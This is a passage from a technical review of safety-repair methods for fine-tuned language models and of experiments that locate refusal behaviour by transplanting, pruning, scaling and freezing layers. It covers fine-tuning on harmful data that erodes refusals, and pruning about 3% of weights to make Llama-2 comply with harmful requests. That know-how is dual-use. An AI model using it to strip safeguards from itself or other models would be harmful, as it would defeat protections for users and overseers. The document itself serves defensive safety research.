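- P_L ΔW (I − P_R), inside the output subspace only
- (I − P_L) ΔW P_R, inside the input subspace only
- (I − P_L) ΔW (I − P_R), outside both

The corrected update is the matrix X that minimises

½‖X − ΔW‖² + ½ Σ λ_b‖X_b‖²,

where the sum covers the last three blocks. The first term favours staying close to the original update, and the second penalises whatever remains outside the shared subspace. Because the blocks are perpendicular, each has its own solution. The block inside both subspaces stays as it is, and each of the others shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + λ_b). The penalty is

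λ_b = E_b / (E_in + 0.05 E_total),

where E_b is the energy of the block, E_in that of the block inside both subspaces, and E_total that of the whole update. Finally, the method replaces the result with its closest approximation at the adapter's original rank, because the reweighted blocks can add up to a matrix of higher rank.

The formula can remove most of an update. Suppose the 95% rule keeps a tenth of the directions on each side, and the update points in random directions. Then 1% of its energy falls inside both subspaces, 9% in each of the mixed blocks and 81% outside both. The denominator is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, so the mixed blocks shrink to 40% of their size and the outside block to 7%. The corrected update is about a fifth as long as the original. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues don't report how many directions the rule kept or how much their updates shrank.

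They tested the method on a heavier attack than the dialogue task. The training data combined 19,000 instruction-following examples with 1,000 unsafe ones. The task score was the average accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit constraints such as a required format. To measure safety, they gave the models the AdvBench requests and searched the answers for refusal phrases. All methods repaired the same adapters, and the competing methods used their default settings.

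| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: attack success | Llama-3.2-3B: IFEval | Gemma-3-4B: attack success | Gemma-3-4B: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 2.69% | 73.57% | 2.50% | 76.50% |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 60.58% | 82.96% | 48.85% | 84.42% |
| RESTA | 5.19% | 66.47% | 6.54% | 63.57% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.12% | 80.89% | 4.04% | 85.06% |
| SPLoRA | 52.31% | 81.21% | 50.19% | 86.77% |
| CSULoRA | 1.73% | 79.20% | 1.35% | 85.78% |

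CSULoRA was the only repair that restored safety on both models without dropping below the aligned model's task score. It kept about 60% of the task gain from fine-tuning on Llama and all of it on Gemma. RESTA made both models safe but worse at the task than before fine-tuning.

SPLoRA barely helped, although it outperformed Safe LoRA in its own paper. Its default of ten deletions covers less than a tenth of the adapted modules in either model. The number doesn't change with the severity of the damage, so it may be enough after training on 100 harmful examples but not after 1,000.

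These results suggest that weakening every module a little is more reliable than changing a few, at least under a heavy attack. They don't show that V identified the right parts to weaken. CSULoRA preserves the part of the update along V's main directions, and Ponkshe and colleagues found that Llama-2 was more harmful when they kept this kind of part of a harmful update than when they kept a random part. CSULoRA's safety might come mainly from shrinking the update overall. Scaling each update down uniformly to the length CSULoRA leaves would test this without a base model.

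Marchenko Breneur and colleagues list limitations including the small number of models and a safety measure that detects refusals but does not assess harm.

### Restoring single weights

SOMF tries to find the individual weights where fine-tuning damaged safety and returns them to their aligned values. If θ_aligned is a weight's value before fine-tuning and δ is the change from fine-tuning, the repaired value is θ_aligned + mδ, where m is the weight's entry in a mask. For a weight that went from 0.30 to 0.50, m = 0 returns it to 0.30 and m = 1 leaves it at 0.50.

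The method learns the mask by training a number w for each weight. The probability that the weight's mask entry is 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−w)). A random choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient to train on, so during training the method uses a smooth value between the two. It adjusts the numbers w by direct preference optimisation on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, so that the masked model becomes more likely to give the safe ones. The model's weights don't change.

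Unlike the drift score, this selection rule depends on the model's outputs. It returns a weight to its aligned value because doing so makes safe answers more likely, regardless of any resemblance to V. However, SOMF needs safety data and a training run with one trainable number for every weight in the update.

Yi and colleagues tested SOMF on an uncensored version of WizardLM-7B that they had first aligned themselves. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on five tasks and had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare its answers to 110 harmful questions with those of the original uncensored model. The score seems to be the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, because some scores in the paper are negative. Fine-tuning lowered the average score across the tasks from 76.15 to 37.19. SOMF with a strict 0-or-1 mask raised it to 77.10, compared with 52.14 for RESTA. Task scores stayed within about one point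 of the fine-tuned models'. On questions from BeaverTails, SOMF recovered only part of the loss, raising the score from 8.41 to 33.68, compared with 52.78 for the aligned model.

### Adding safety along selected directions

LSSF refines RESTA. It builds its safety vector in the same way, from a copy of the model corrupted with 500 harmful examples. Adding the whole vector can damage task performance, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to components that suppress general abilities. They therefore add only the part that lies along directions the aligned model uses when it refuses.

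To find these directions, the method runs the aligned model on 128 harmful requests paired with its own refusals and records the output of each module. Singular value decomposition ranks the directions of this output by strength. The method keeps the top r directions, projects the safety vector onto them and adds the result to the fine-tuned weights, scaling the strongest directions up relative to the others.

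The number of directions kept, r, is larger for modules whose output is spread over many directions. Let pᵢ be the share of the output's energy along direction i. Each direction contributes −pᵢ log pᵢ to the entropy, and the method keeps enough directions for their contributions to exceed a set share of the total entropy. For example, with energy shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first direction holds 70% of the energy but contributes only 31% of the entropy, and the first two contribute 71%. A 60% threshold would therefore keep two directions if applied to entropy, but only one if applied to energy.

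When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sort news stories by topic (AG News), its refusal rate on AdvBench fell to 4%. LSSF raised the refusal rate to 100% and lowered accuracy from 86% to 85%. RESTA raised the refusal rate to only 51% and lowered accuracy to 69%. On Yahoo Answers, where the task is to sort questions by topic, RESTA lowered accuracy from 63% to 25%, while LSSF's accuracy was 64%. The gap was much smaller on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the two methods had the same accuracy on AG News, and RESTA refused 99% of AdvBench requests while LSSF refused 100%.

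Restricting the safety vector to selected directions therefore seems to protect task performance where the full vector damages it. The explanation is less certain, because Zhou and colleagues describe the safety subspace as isolated from general abilities, which is hard to reconcile with the overlaps that Ponkshe and colleagues found. A model that refuses too much could also have a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests.

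### Replacing entries of the LoRA matrices

NLSR takes its replacement weights from a model built to be safer than the aligned one. Yi and colleagues trained two LoRA versions of Llama-3-8B, one on safe answers and a second, safer one on preferences between harmful and harmless answers. They then extrapolated beyond the safer one:

W_ref = (1 + β)W_safer − βW_safe, with β = 0.9.

If an entry is 0.02 in the first version and 0.05 in the safer one, it becomes 1.9 × 0.05 − 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.077 in the reference model.

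To choose the entries, NLSR records each module's output on safety data, finds the low-rank version of the module that best preserves that output, and selects the 20% of entries with the largest values, which the paper calls "neurons". It then computes the cosine similarity between these entries in the reference model and the same entries after fine-tuning. NLSR picks the modules to repair at random, favoring those with low similarity, and on average at least half the modules stay unchanged. In the modules it picks, it replaces the selected entries with the reference ones and keeps the rest of the fine-tuned update.

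The researchers compared NLSR with Safe LoRA on three tasks whose training data was 5% harmful. Beaver-dam-7B judged the answers.

| Task | Harmfulness rate: no repair | Safe LoRA | NLSR | Task accuracy: no repair | Safe LoRA | NLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 56.6% | 52.1% | 20.4% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| AG News | 55.7% | 48.5% | 19.7% | 88.8% | 75.7% | 87.8% |
| GSM8K | 53.2% | 45.0% | 15.4% | 51.0% | 27.2% | 55.6% |

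Safe LoRA did much worse here than in its own paper. It removed little of the harm and nearly halved accuracy on GSM8K. The setting was different, with a threshold of 0.6 instead of 0.35, a LoRA rank of 128 instead of 8, and a model that the researchers had themselves aligned on a few thousand examples.

Part of NLSR's advantage comes from its reference model. When Yi and colleagues took the replacement entries from the aligned model without extrapolating, the harmfulness rate on AG News was 44.4%, versus 29.9% with extrapolation. The 29.9% should match the 19.7% in the table, since the reported settings are the same. The random draw of modules may explain some of the difference. SafeMERGE's safety adapter has a similar effect.

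The choice of entries also matters. On SST-2, replacing randomly chosen entries lowered the harmfulness rate from 56.6% to 46.1%, while replacing those chosen by NLSR lowered it to 20.4%. Choosing entries with Wanda and SNIP, two standard methods for finding important weights, gave 31.4% and 30.1%. The random control tests the choice of entries within modules, but not the choice of modules. Updating layers 8 to 11 reduced harmfulness the most, but substantially lowered accuracy on AG News.

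## Where safety sits in a model: what independent experiments find

SafeMERGE and the other repair methods each use a rule to choose which parts of a model to repair, and their developers mostly judge the rule by how the repaired model behaves. Other researchers have looked for the weights behind refusals more directly, by copying, deleting or scaling parts of a model and counting how often it then refuses. None of them used the drift score, so their results can serve as a check on the modules it flags.

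Their answers disagree at first sight. Part of the reason is that "this layer carries safety" can mean four different things.

### Four meanings and four experiments

- Sufficiency: adding the part brings refusals. The experiment is a transplant, which copies the part from an aligned model into an unaligned one.
- Necessity: removing the part ends refusals. The experiment deletes weights or whole layers from an aligned model and checks that the model can still do other things.
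- Sensitivity: strengthening or weakening the part changes how often the model refuses. The experiment multiplies the part's weights by a number close to 1.
- Readability: the part's activations show whether a prompt is harmful or harmless. The experiment only observes the model and changes nothing in it.

A part can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose one layer recognises a harmful request, a later layer turns this into a decision to refuse, and a layer near the end produces the words of the refusal. Removing any one of the three ends refusals, so each is necessary. Copying just one into a model that lacks the other two does not make it refuse, so none is sufficient. An observer could tell that the request is harmful from every layer after the one that recognises it, including layers that only pass the signal along. If instead two layers could each trigger a refusal alone,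 both would be sufficient and neither necessary.

A layer-selective merge relies on safer weights in a few modules being enough, or nearly enough, to restore refusals. But it starts from a model that has lost only some of its refusals, which is probably easier to fix than one that never learned to refuse.

All layer numbers in this section count from 0, so the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B run from 0 to 31.

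### Copying weights from a safer model

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested sufficiency most directly by copying selected weights from safety-trained models into unaligned models of the same architecture. They read every answer by hand.

The experiments used two pairs of models. The first is RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 28 layers. RealSafe's safety training used about 15,000 examples, roughly two thirds of them direct harmful requests and the rest jailbreaks. The DeepSeek model already had instruction and reasoning training, so the difference between the two should come mostly from safety training and isolate it better than SafeMERGE's V does.

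The second pair, with 32 layers, is saferlhf_ultra_sft and Llama-3.1-8B. Zong and colleagues describe saferlhf_ultra_sft as a safety fine-tune of the instruct release, but they name plain Llama-3.1-8B as its partner. If the partner is Meta's base model, these transplants also bring in Meta's instruction training.

For each test, Zong and colleagues kept only prompts that the aligned model refused and the unaligned model answered. The initial tests used up to 30 prompts per benchmark. A later check on the RealSafe pair used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, with these results:

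| Weights copied from RealSafe | Refusals of 100 harmful prompts | Refusals of 100 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Five middle layers | 8 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 8 | 0 |
| First half of the network (0–13) | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the network (14–27) | 44 | 7 |
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All feed-forward weights | 61 | 33 |

The feed-forward weights bring far more refusals than the attention weights. In the smaller tests on both pairs, they brought at least 2.7 times as many on every benchmark. But the feed-forward weights alone don't bring all the refusals. Copying all the weights would produce RealSafe, which refused all 100 harmful prompts when Zong and colleagues selected them. The feed-forward transplant brings 61 refusals and the attention transplant 8, so around 30 appear only when both kinds of weight are present.

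The feed-forward matrices also hold about seven times as many weights as the attention matrices in this architecture, so the two transplants add a similar number of refusals per weight. The result shows where most of the transferable refusal behaviour is, but it is weaker evidence that feed-forward weights are specialised for refusing.

Four very different transplants all scored 8, which may reflect background noise. The models sampled their answers at temperature 0.6, so the unaligned model might refuse a few of the 100 prompts on a second run even without a transplant. Zong and colleagues do not report such a rerun. If the background were around 8, transplanting the attention weights alone would have had almost no effect.

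Zong and colleagues chose the harmless prompts by the analogous filter, which presumably kept those that the aligned model wrongly refused. If so, with 33 refusals the feed-forward transplant copied a third of RealSafe's mistakes, and 33% is not the rate at which the hybrid would refuse ordinary questions. Even so, the weights that brought the largest number of useful refusals also brought the largest number of mistaken ones.

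### Which feed-forward layers matter

Zong and colleagues divided the feed-forward weights into groups of four layers and transplanted each group alone. On the 100 harmful prompts, layers 8–11 produced the most refusals, 13, followed by layers 20–23 with 11 and layers 4–7 with 8. The other four groups each produced between 4 and 7. The researchers then built up a larger transplant, starting with the best group and adding at each step the one that raised refusals most.

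| Layers added | Refusals of 100 harmful prompts |
|---|---|
| 8–11 | 13 |
| 16–19 | 29 |
| 20–23 | 42 |
| 24–27 | 52 |
| 4–7 | 54 |
| 12–15 | 64 |
| 0–3 | 61 |

Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal behaviour is concentrated in the middle of the network, around layers 8–11. Those layers are the best single group, but they beat layers 20–23 by only two prompts, and in the build-up the refusals are spread over more layers. Layers 16–19 brought at most 7 refusals alone but added 16 alongside layers 8–11. The three groups from 16 to 27 account for 39 of the 64 refusals at the peak. In the coarser test, the second half of the network brought nearly twice as many refusals as the first half, which includes layers 8–11.

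So a group's score on its own is a poor guide to its value in combination with other groups. A repair that ranks modules one at a time, as SafeMERGE does, could miss modules that matter only together.

The fall from 64 to 61 at the last step is part of the evidence that adding aligned weights can reduce refusals. Some of the 30-prompt tests showed bigger drops, for example from 24 to 19 refusals on a benchmark called TwinPrompt. Random variation could explain much of this. Zong and colleagues also counted refusals of 30 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a test of excessive caution, while adding the groups in three different orders. All three orders end with the same model, because every feed-forward group has been added by then, but the final counts were 3, 3 and 6.

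They then copied layers 8–11 one at a time. Layer 8 looked strongest, producing 3, 5 and 6 refusals out of 30 on the three harmful benchmarks, compared with 7, 3 and 10 when all four layers were copied. But on one benchmark, layer 8 alone produced 5 refusals, while layers 8 and 10 together produced none. These counts are too small to establish that layer 8 is special.

The evidence from the Llama pair is weaker still. Zong and colleagues note that the search picked layers 8–11 first in all six combinations of model and benchmark. In the Llama pair, however, those layers produced 3 refusals over 90 prompts, and the other seven groups of layers produced 1 in total. On one benchmark no group produced any refusals, so a tie-breaking rule that counts other safe answers must have decided the order. All the feed-forward weights combined produced 42 refusals on the same 90 prompts.

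In this pair, the search added layers 20–23 last on two benchmarks, which raised refusals from 12 to 21 on one and from 12 to 17 on the other. It had not selected them earlier because, at every step, adding some other group produced at least as many refusals.

The halves also behave differently in the two pairs. In the Llama pair, layers 0–15 brought 30 refusals over the 90 prompts and layers 16–31 brought only 2. A repair tuned to the depth that matters in one model could therefore miss it in another. (NLSR, the repair that replaces single LoRA entries, reduced harmfulness most when it updated layers 8 to 11 of Llama-3-8B, which matches the transplants if that paper also counts from 0.)

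The models in both pairs have 7 to 8 billion weights, and only the RealSafe pair went through the larger test. The prompt filter sharpens the contrast between the models, but it also limits the conclusions the results support, because it leaves out every harmful request that both models refuse or both answer.

### Deleting weights and layers

Testing whether particular weights are necessary for refusal is harder than testing whether they are sufficient, because deleting enough of any model will stop it refusing, if only because it produces nonsense. A useful experiment has to find weights that refusals depend on but other abilities don't.

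Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, estimated how important each weight in Llama-2-7B-Chat and the 13B version is for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for following ordinary instructions. They then deleted only the weights that were important for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. They repeated this with ranks, which are directions in a module's output, instead of individual weights.

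About 3% of the weights, or 2.5% of the ranks, were critical in this sense. Without them, the 7B model complied with nearly all the harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

The 3% includes only the weights that researchers can separate from general ability, and refusals depend on others as well. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights that scored highest for refusals, without sparing the shared ones, the model also lost its safety, but its accuracy fell to about 35%. The model therefore needs many of the weights behind refusals for everything else it does. This fits Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that no set of weight directions belongs to safety alone.

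Wei and colleagues also measured how much the top weights for safety and for general ability overlap in each module. They found less overlap in feed-forward modules than in attention modules, and the same held for ranks. Zong and colleagues cite this as support for their own result, but overlap doesn't measure how much of the safety a module contains. Safety could be well separated from other abilities in feed-forward modules without being mostly located there, and the reverse is also possible.

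If refusals depend on so few weights, protecting those weights during fine-tuning might preserve the refusals. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the top-scoring weights while they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless examples from Alpaca. After training on 10 examples, the model complied with 53% of harmful requests when no weights were frozen and 34% when 48% were frozen. After 50 and 100 examples, the rates were 91% and 94% respectively, whether or not that many weights were frozen. Freezing 67% of the weights lowered these rates only to 85% and 89%.

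Their explanation is that fine-tuning creates new paths through the network that bypass the old safety mechanism. The original model can need the safety weights to refuse requests even if fine-tuning does its damage elsewhere. Restoring those weights won't help if they never changed.

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) removed runs of consecutive layers and checked whether the shortened model answered harmful requests. They then counted which layers appeared most often in the removals that made it answer. These layers were nearly all early, 4–6 in the aligned Llama-2-7B and 2–6 in Mistral-7B. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that early layers also do basic work in understanding the prompt, so deleting them is a less precise test than deleting the weights that matter only for refusals.

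They then trained selected layers of Mistral-7B to steer the model towards refusals. Averaged over four kinds of jailbreak, the attack success rate was 96% before this editing, 21% after editing only layer 4, 25% after editing only layer 13, and 87% after editing only layer 26. Editing layer 13 worked almost as well as editing layer 4, although layer 13 was not among the layers identified by deletion. A module can therefore be a good target for a safety update even if the original refusals did not depend on it.

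### Scaling layers

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) look for the single block of consecutive layers that most affects refusals. They find its bounds in two stages.

The first stage finds a rough range of layers. Li and colleagues put every question into the same template, so the last token of the prompt is always the same and enters the network as the same vector. They recorded this vector after each layer for 100 ordinary and 100 malicious questions, and compared random pairs. In the early layers, the vectors for an ordinary and a malicious question are as similar as those for two ordinary questions. Somewhere in the middle layers, the mixed pairs become less similar than the ordinary pairs, and this gap widens and then levels off. The rough range runs from the layer where the gap appears to the layer where it stops growing. The base versions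 of three of the models show no such gap at any layer, so it seems to come from training after pretraining.

The second stage refines the bounds by scaling. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, which passes through the whole network. Multiplying a layer's weights by a number α slightly above 1 increases the layer's contribution to that sum. (The increase can be larger than α suggests. A feed-forward block in these models multiplies its input by three matrices, so if Li and colleagues scaled all three by 1.15, the block's output would grow by a factor of up to about 1.5.)

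The researchers first tried to measure the effect by counting answers to harmful requests, but the models were already too safe for this count to change much. Scaling layers 7–12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2 cut the number of harmful requests it was inclined to answer from 29 to 9, and scaling layers 6–12 also gave 9. They then measured excessive refusals, which have more room to change, using 721 harmless questions with dangerous-sounding verbs, like "How to kill time?".

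In Li and colleagues' search on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the unmodified model refuses 169 of the 721 questions. With α = 1.15, scaling layers 9–12 raises this to 187, layers 9–13 to 227 and layers 9–14 to 237. Adding layer 15 lowers it to 218, so the upper bound is 14. They then extend the range downwards. Refusals rise to 263, 268 and 297 as layers 8, 7 and 6 are added, then drop to 189 with layer 5, so the final range is layers 6–14.

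The same procedure gives layers 6–12 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6–11 for Gemma-2B-it, which has only 18 layers, and 11–15 for Phi-3-mini. For Phi-3-mini, weakening layers with α = 0.8 lowered refusals from 270 to 149, strengthening them with α = 1.2 raised refusals to 368, and both methods gave the same range. This agreement is reassuring because a disruption unrelated to safety would be unlikely to push refusals in opposite directions.

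The search can only return one unbroken run of layers. It moves one bound at a time from a starting point in the middle, so it would miss a second group further along, like the later layers that added many refusals in Zong and colleagues' build-up. Because the test questions are harmless, the procedure finds the layers that make a model overreact to certain words. Li and colleagues assume these layers also make it refuse harmful requests.

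Li and colleagues write that their layer ranges differ entirely from those of Zhao and colleagues. This slightly overstates the difference for Llama-2-7B, where both ranges include layer 6.

### Freezing the layers during fine-tuning

The stronger evidence for these ranges comes from fine-tuning with those layers frozen. Li and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 harmless examples from a dataset of financial and general conversations, then measured the share of 520 harmful requests it would answer. They compared freezing the safety layers with freezing all the layers before them, or layers after them. They also froze scattered weights, chosen by Wei and colleagues' method, in the same proportion as the safety layers.

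| Model | Safety layers | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Earlier layers frozen | Later layers frozen | Scattered weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 5.77% | 44.42% | 9.62% | 59.42% | 37.31% | 43.65% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6–14 | 1.35% | 10.58% | 2.88% | 33.65% | 13.65% | 12.69% |
| Gemma-2B-it | 6–11 | 3.27% | 18.27% | 5.58% | 19.42% | 19.81% | 17.69% |
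| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 0.77% | 40.00% | 7.12% | 34.04% | 35.12% | 38.46% |

Freezing the safety layers prevented most of the damage in all four models. The number of frozen layers doesn't explain this, because freezing Llama-3's 19 later layers (13–31) did little, even though it has only 7 safety layers. Freezing the earlier layers made both Llama models considerably less safe than freezing nothing, perhaps because it forced more of the change into the layers that matter for safety. Freezing the safety layers had little effect on task performance. Scores for similarity to the reference answers differed by at most 0.022 from those after ordinary fine-tuning.

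This is good evidence that harmless fine-tuning does most of its damage in the middle layers. Li and colleagues also found that freezing only parts of the range protected the models less than freezing all of it. They did not report freezing an equally wide, overlapping range that starts a few layers earlier or later, which would test the exact bounds more precisely.

Both methods froze the same share of each model under the same training conditions, so these factors don't explain the contrast with the scattered weights. Li and colleagues suggest that many of the scattered weights may have more to do with understanding language than with safety. Another possible reason is that freezing a whole layer keeps its response to any given input exactly as it was, while freezing only some of its weights lets the others change that response.

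Freezing the safety layers protected the models less when the training data contained harmful examples. With 50 harmful examples added to 1,000 harmless ones, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful rate was 26.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 7.9% with those layers frozen. With 200 harmful examples, the rates were 93.5% and 68.3%. On Phi-3-mini they were 98.8% and 78.8%. Keeping the aligned weights in the safety layers was not enough to keep either model refusing. A merge that restores only the middle layers could fail in the same way after training on seriously harmful data.

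Li and colleagues also ran a limited transplant, copying layers 16–31 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct into the base model, Llama-3-8B. The hybrid wrote much better answers, which GPT-4o rated 3.19 out of 5 on average for coherence and detail, compared with 1.88 for the base model. But it showed no tendency to refuse. This agrees with Zong and colleagues' results for their Llama pair, where the second half of the layers brought almost no refusals.

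The opposite transplant, of the first half including the safety layers, produced a hybrid that scored 2.03 for coherence. Li and colleagues don't report whether that hybrid refused anything, which would have directly tested whether their safety layers are sufficient.

### Reading activations

The gap between ordinary and malicious questions in Li and colleagues' first stage is a readability result, and so is a measurement by Zhao and colleagues, who compared the activations for harmful and benign versions of the same prompts. The activations were similar up to layer 10 and clearly different from layer 11 onwards. In both cases the difference persists to the end of the network, or close to it, as expected, because the residual stream passes on what earlier layers have added unless a later layer removes it.

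In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) measured readability at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT, in eight languages. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. At each layer, they looked for the features that best predict whether the model's answer will be harmful.

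The prompts were 7,745 questions on ethically dubious uses of technology, and judge models labelled each answer as harmful or harmless. The features therefore predict whether the model will comply, whereas the comparisons by Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues concern whether the question is harmful. A model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it, as Guo and colleagues suggested of fine-tuned models, so the two signals could appear at different depths.

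In early layers, no feature predicted the answer in any model or language. The signal had one peak for harmful answers and one for harmless answers in each model and language, and 45 of these 48 peaks were in the last third of the network. The other three were in Llama, at layers 14, 18 and 19. In English, the two peaks were at layers 19 and 23 in Llama, 21 and 25 in Qwen, and 40 and 38 in Gemma, which has 42 layers.

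A feature that predicts the model's answer should be easiest to find in the late layers, where the answer is nearly fixed, whichever layers determined it. A late peak therefore does not mean that the late layers determine the answer. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also changed features directly. When they strengthened five features associated with harmless answers at layer 18 of Llama, one of the three exceptional peaks, harmful answers in German fell by about 12 percentage points. They also found that changing safety features can push the output into the wrong language when the safety and language features point in similar directions.

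Wei and colleagues have the clearest evidence that a part of a model can carry a readable safety signal without being necessary for refusals. They trained a simple classifier on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat (the parallel units that make up its attention modules) to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. More than half of the heads did this with over 95% accuracy. But deleting the heads with the best classifiers was less effective at ending refusals than deleting the weights chosen for their importance to refusals, at every level of remaining accuracy on the general tests. Because the signal appears in so many heads, detecting it can't narrow down which modules produce it.

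According to Zong and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in the activations strongly controls refusal in each model they studied. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) argue instead that many directions, forming a cone, control refusal.

### The results side by side

The table lists where each experiment located safety. Llama-2-7B is the only model with results from several methods. Deleting layers points to layers 4–6 and scaling them points to layers 6–14, so the two ranges overlap only at layer 6. In the other models, interventions mostly point to the early and middle layers, while predicting harmful answers points to the late layers. The main exception among the interventions is the RealSafe pair, where they point to the second half of the layers.

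| Test | Model (number of layers) | Layers | Module type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant (Zong and colleagues) | RealSafe-R1-7B into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (28) | 8–11 as the best single group, 14–27 as the better half | Feed-forward far more than attention |
| Transplant (Zong and colleagues) | saferlhf_ultra_sft into Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 8–11 on very few refusals, 0–15 as the better half | Feed-forward far more than attention |
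| Deleting weights (Wei and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat (32) and 13B-Chat (40) | No range given | Both, with safety easier to separate in feed-forward |
| Deleting layers (Zhao and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B (32) | 4–6 | Whole layers |
| Deleting layers (Zhao and colleagues) | Mistral-7B (32) | 2–6 | Whole layers |
| Scaling layers (Li and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat (32) | 6–14 | Whole layers |
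| Scaling layers (Li and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32) | 6–12 | Whole layers |
| Scaling layers (Li and colleagues) | Gemma-2B-it (18) | 6–11 | Whole layers |
| Scaling layers (Li and colleagues) | Phi-3-mini (32) | 11–15 | Whole layers |
| Reading activations (Upadhyaya and Sikdar) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32) | 23–31 for 13 of 16 peaks | Residual stream after each layer |
| Reading activations (Upadhyaya and Sikdar) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28) | 21–27 | Residual stream after each layer |
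| Reading activations (Upadhyaya and Sikdar) | Gemma-2-9B-IT (42) | 28–40 | Residual stream after each layer |

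## Whether the flagged modules are the ones that carry safety

Djuhera and colleagues call the modules that SafeMERGE flags "unsafe" and describe the method as merging "only the degraded layers". These are claims about damage. It is easy to go one step further and conclude that a model's safety depends on the flagged modules, which is the question that other researchers approached with transplants, deletion and scaling. That conclusion needs four assumptions:

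- V stands for safety.
- A low drift score means that an update has moved a module away from V.
- This movement caused the loss of refusals.
- Repairing the low-scoring modules brings refusals back because safety sits in them.

### Testing the assumptions

The evidence that V represents safety is weak, because V also contains everything else that post-training changed. A low score is also weak evidence that an update moves away from V, because the score ignores the update's sign and can be 1 even when the update misses V's strongest direction.

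Hsu and colleagues hypothesise that departure from V is the "root cause" of the lost refusals. If so, fine-tuning that does more harm should produce more low scores, or lower ones. In the SafeMERGE experiments, training Llama-2 on GSM8K raised its harmfulness rate on DirectHarm by 22.8 points, while training on PubMedQA raised it by 7.5. Djuhera and colleagues report only one count of merged modules for Llama-2, 28. If that count applies to both tasks, they produced the same number of low scores, although GSM8K raised the harmfulness rate about three times as much. The scores may have been lower after GSM8K, but the paper doesn't list them. Ponkshe and colleagues' projections also count against the hypothesis, because in Llama-2 the part of a harmful update along V's strongest directions did more harm than random parts did.

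There is better evidence that repairing a few low-scoring modules restores refusals. Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 harmless dialogue summaries, which raised its attack success rate from 3.03% to 9.70% (from about 10 to 32 of 330 harmful requests). Projecting seven modules lowered the rate to 3.94% (about 13 requests) and slightly raised the summary score, from 49.57 to 50.96. Safe LoRA uses no safety adapter, so the improvement must come from changing the task update in those seven modules.

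In the same test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmless training raised the rate only from 6.36% to 7.27%, so there was little to repair. Projection brought the rate down to 6.97% but also lowered the summary score by 1.4 points.

The Llama-2 result shows that the seven updates contributed to the damage. It doesn't show that the other 57 contributed less, or that the model's refusals depend on those seven modules more than on others.

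### Where safety sits, where the damage is and where a repair works

These three places can differ. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request when its refusal signal is at least 0.8. Module A, in an early layer, detects the request and produces a signal of strength a. Module B, in a later layer, multiplies this signal by b. Module C, also in a later layer, can add c to the result. The refusal signal is then a × b + c.

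In the aligned model, a and b are 1 and c is 0, so the signal is 1 and the model refuses. Fine-tuning lowers a to 0.5, so the signal falls to 0.5 and the model complies. A developer can bring the signal back to 1 by returning a to 1, raising b to 2, or raising c to 0.5.

| Module | Did the original refusals depend on it? | Did fine-tuning damage it? | Can a change here restore refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
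| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | No | Yes |

A successful repair in module C would not show where safety was located or where the damage occurred. SafeMERGE could repair a model this way because it blends in an update trained on refusals, which can add a refusal signal to a module that had none. Safe LoRA mostly weakens what fine-tuning added, so its repairs have to act on updates that did some harm. Its results are therefore better evidence of where the damage occurred than SafeMERGE's.

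Even Safe LoRA's results don't show that the damage is concentrated. Suppose each of Llama-2's 64 updated modules lowers the refusal signal by 0.005, from 1 to 0.68 in total, and the model refuses at 0.7 or above. Removing the updates from any seven modules raises the signal to 0.715, and the model refuses again. Real requests have different thresholds, so the recovery would be more gradual, but repairing a few modules could still look impressive when the damage is spread evenly.

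The freezing experiments give the most direct evidence of where the damage is. Li and colleagues repeated them with training data that contains nothing harmful but weakens refusals far more than ordinary examples do. In one dataset, every answer opens with an affirmative phrase, and in another, half of the examples pair such an opening with a trigger in the instruction. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 1.35% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on these datasets, it answered 58.85% and 60.58%. With layers 6–14 frozen, the rates were 6.73% and 5.58%.

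Layers 6–14 are also the layers where scaling changes refusals most. In this model, harmless fine-tuning therefore seems to do its damage in roughly the same layers where refusals are most sensitive, so the gap in the example above may be small in practice. However, this evidence comes from full fine-tuning, which changes every matrix in a layer, while SafeMERGE's adapters change only two.

### What research on editing facts found

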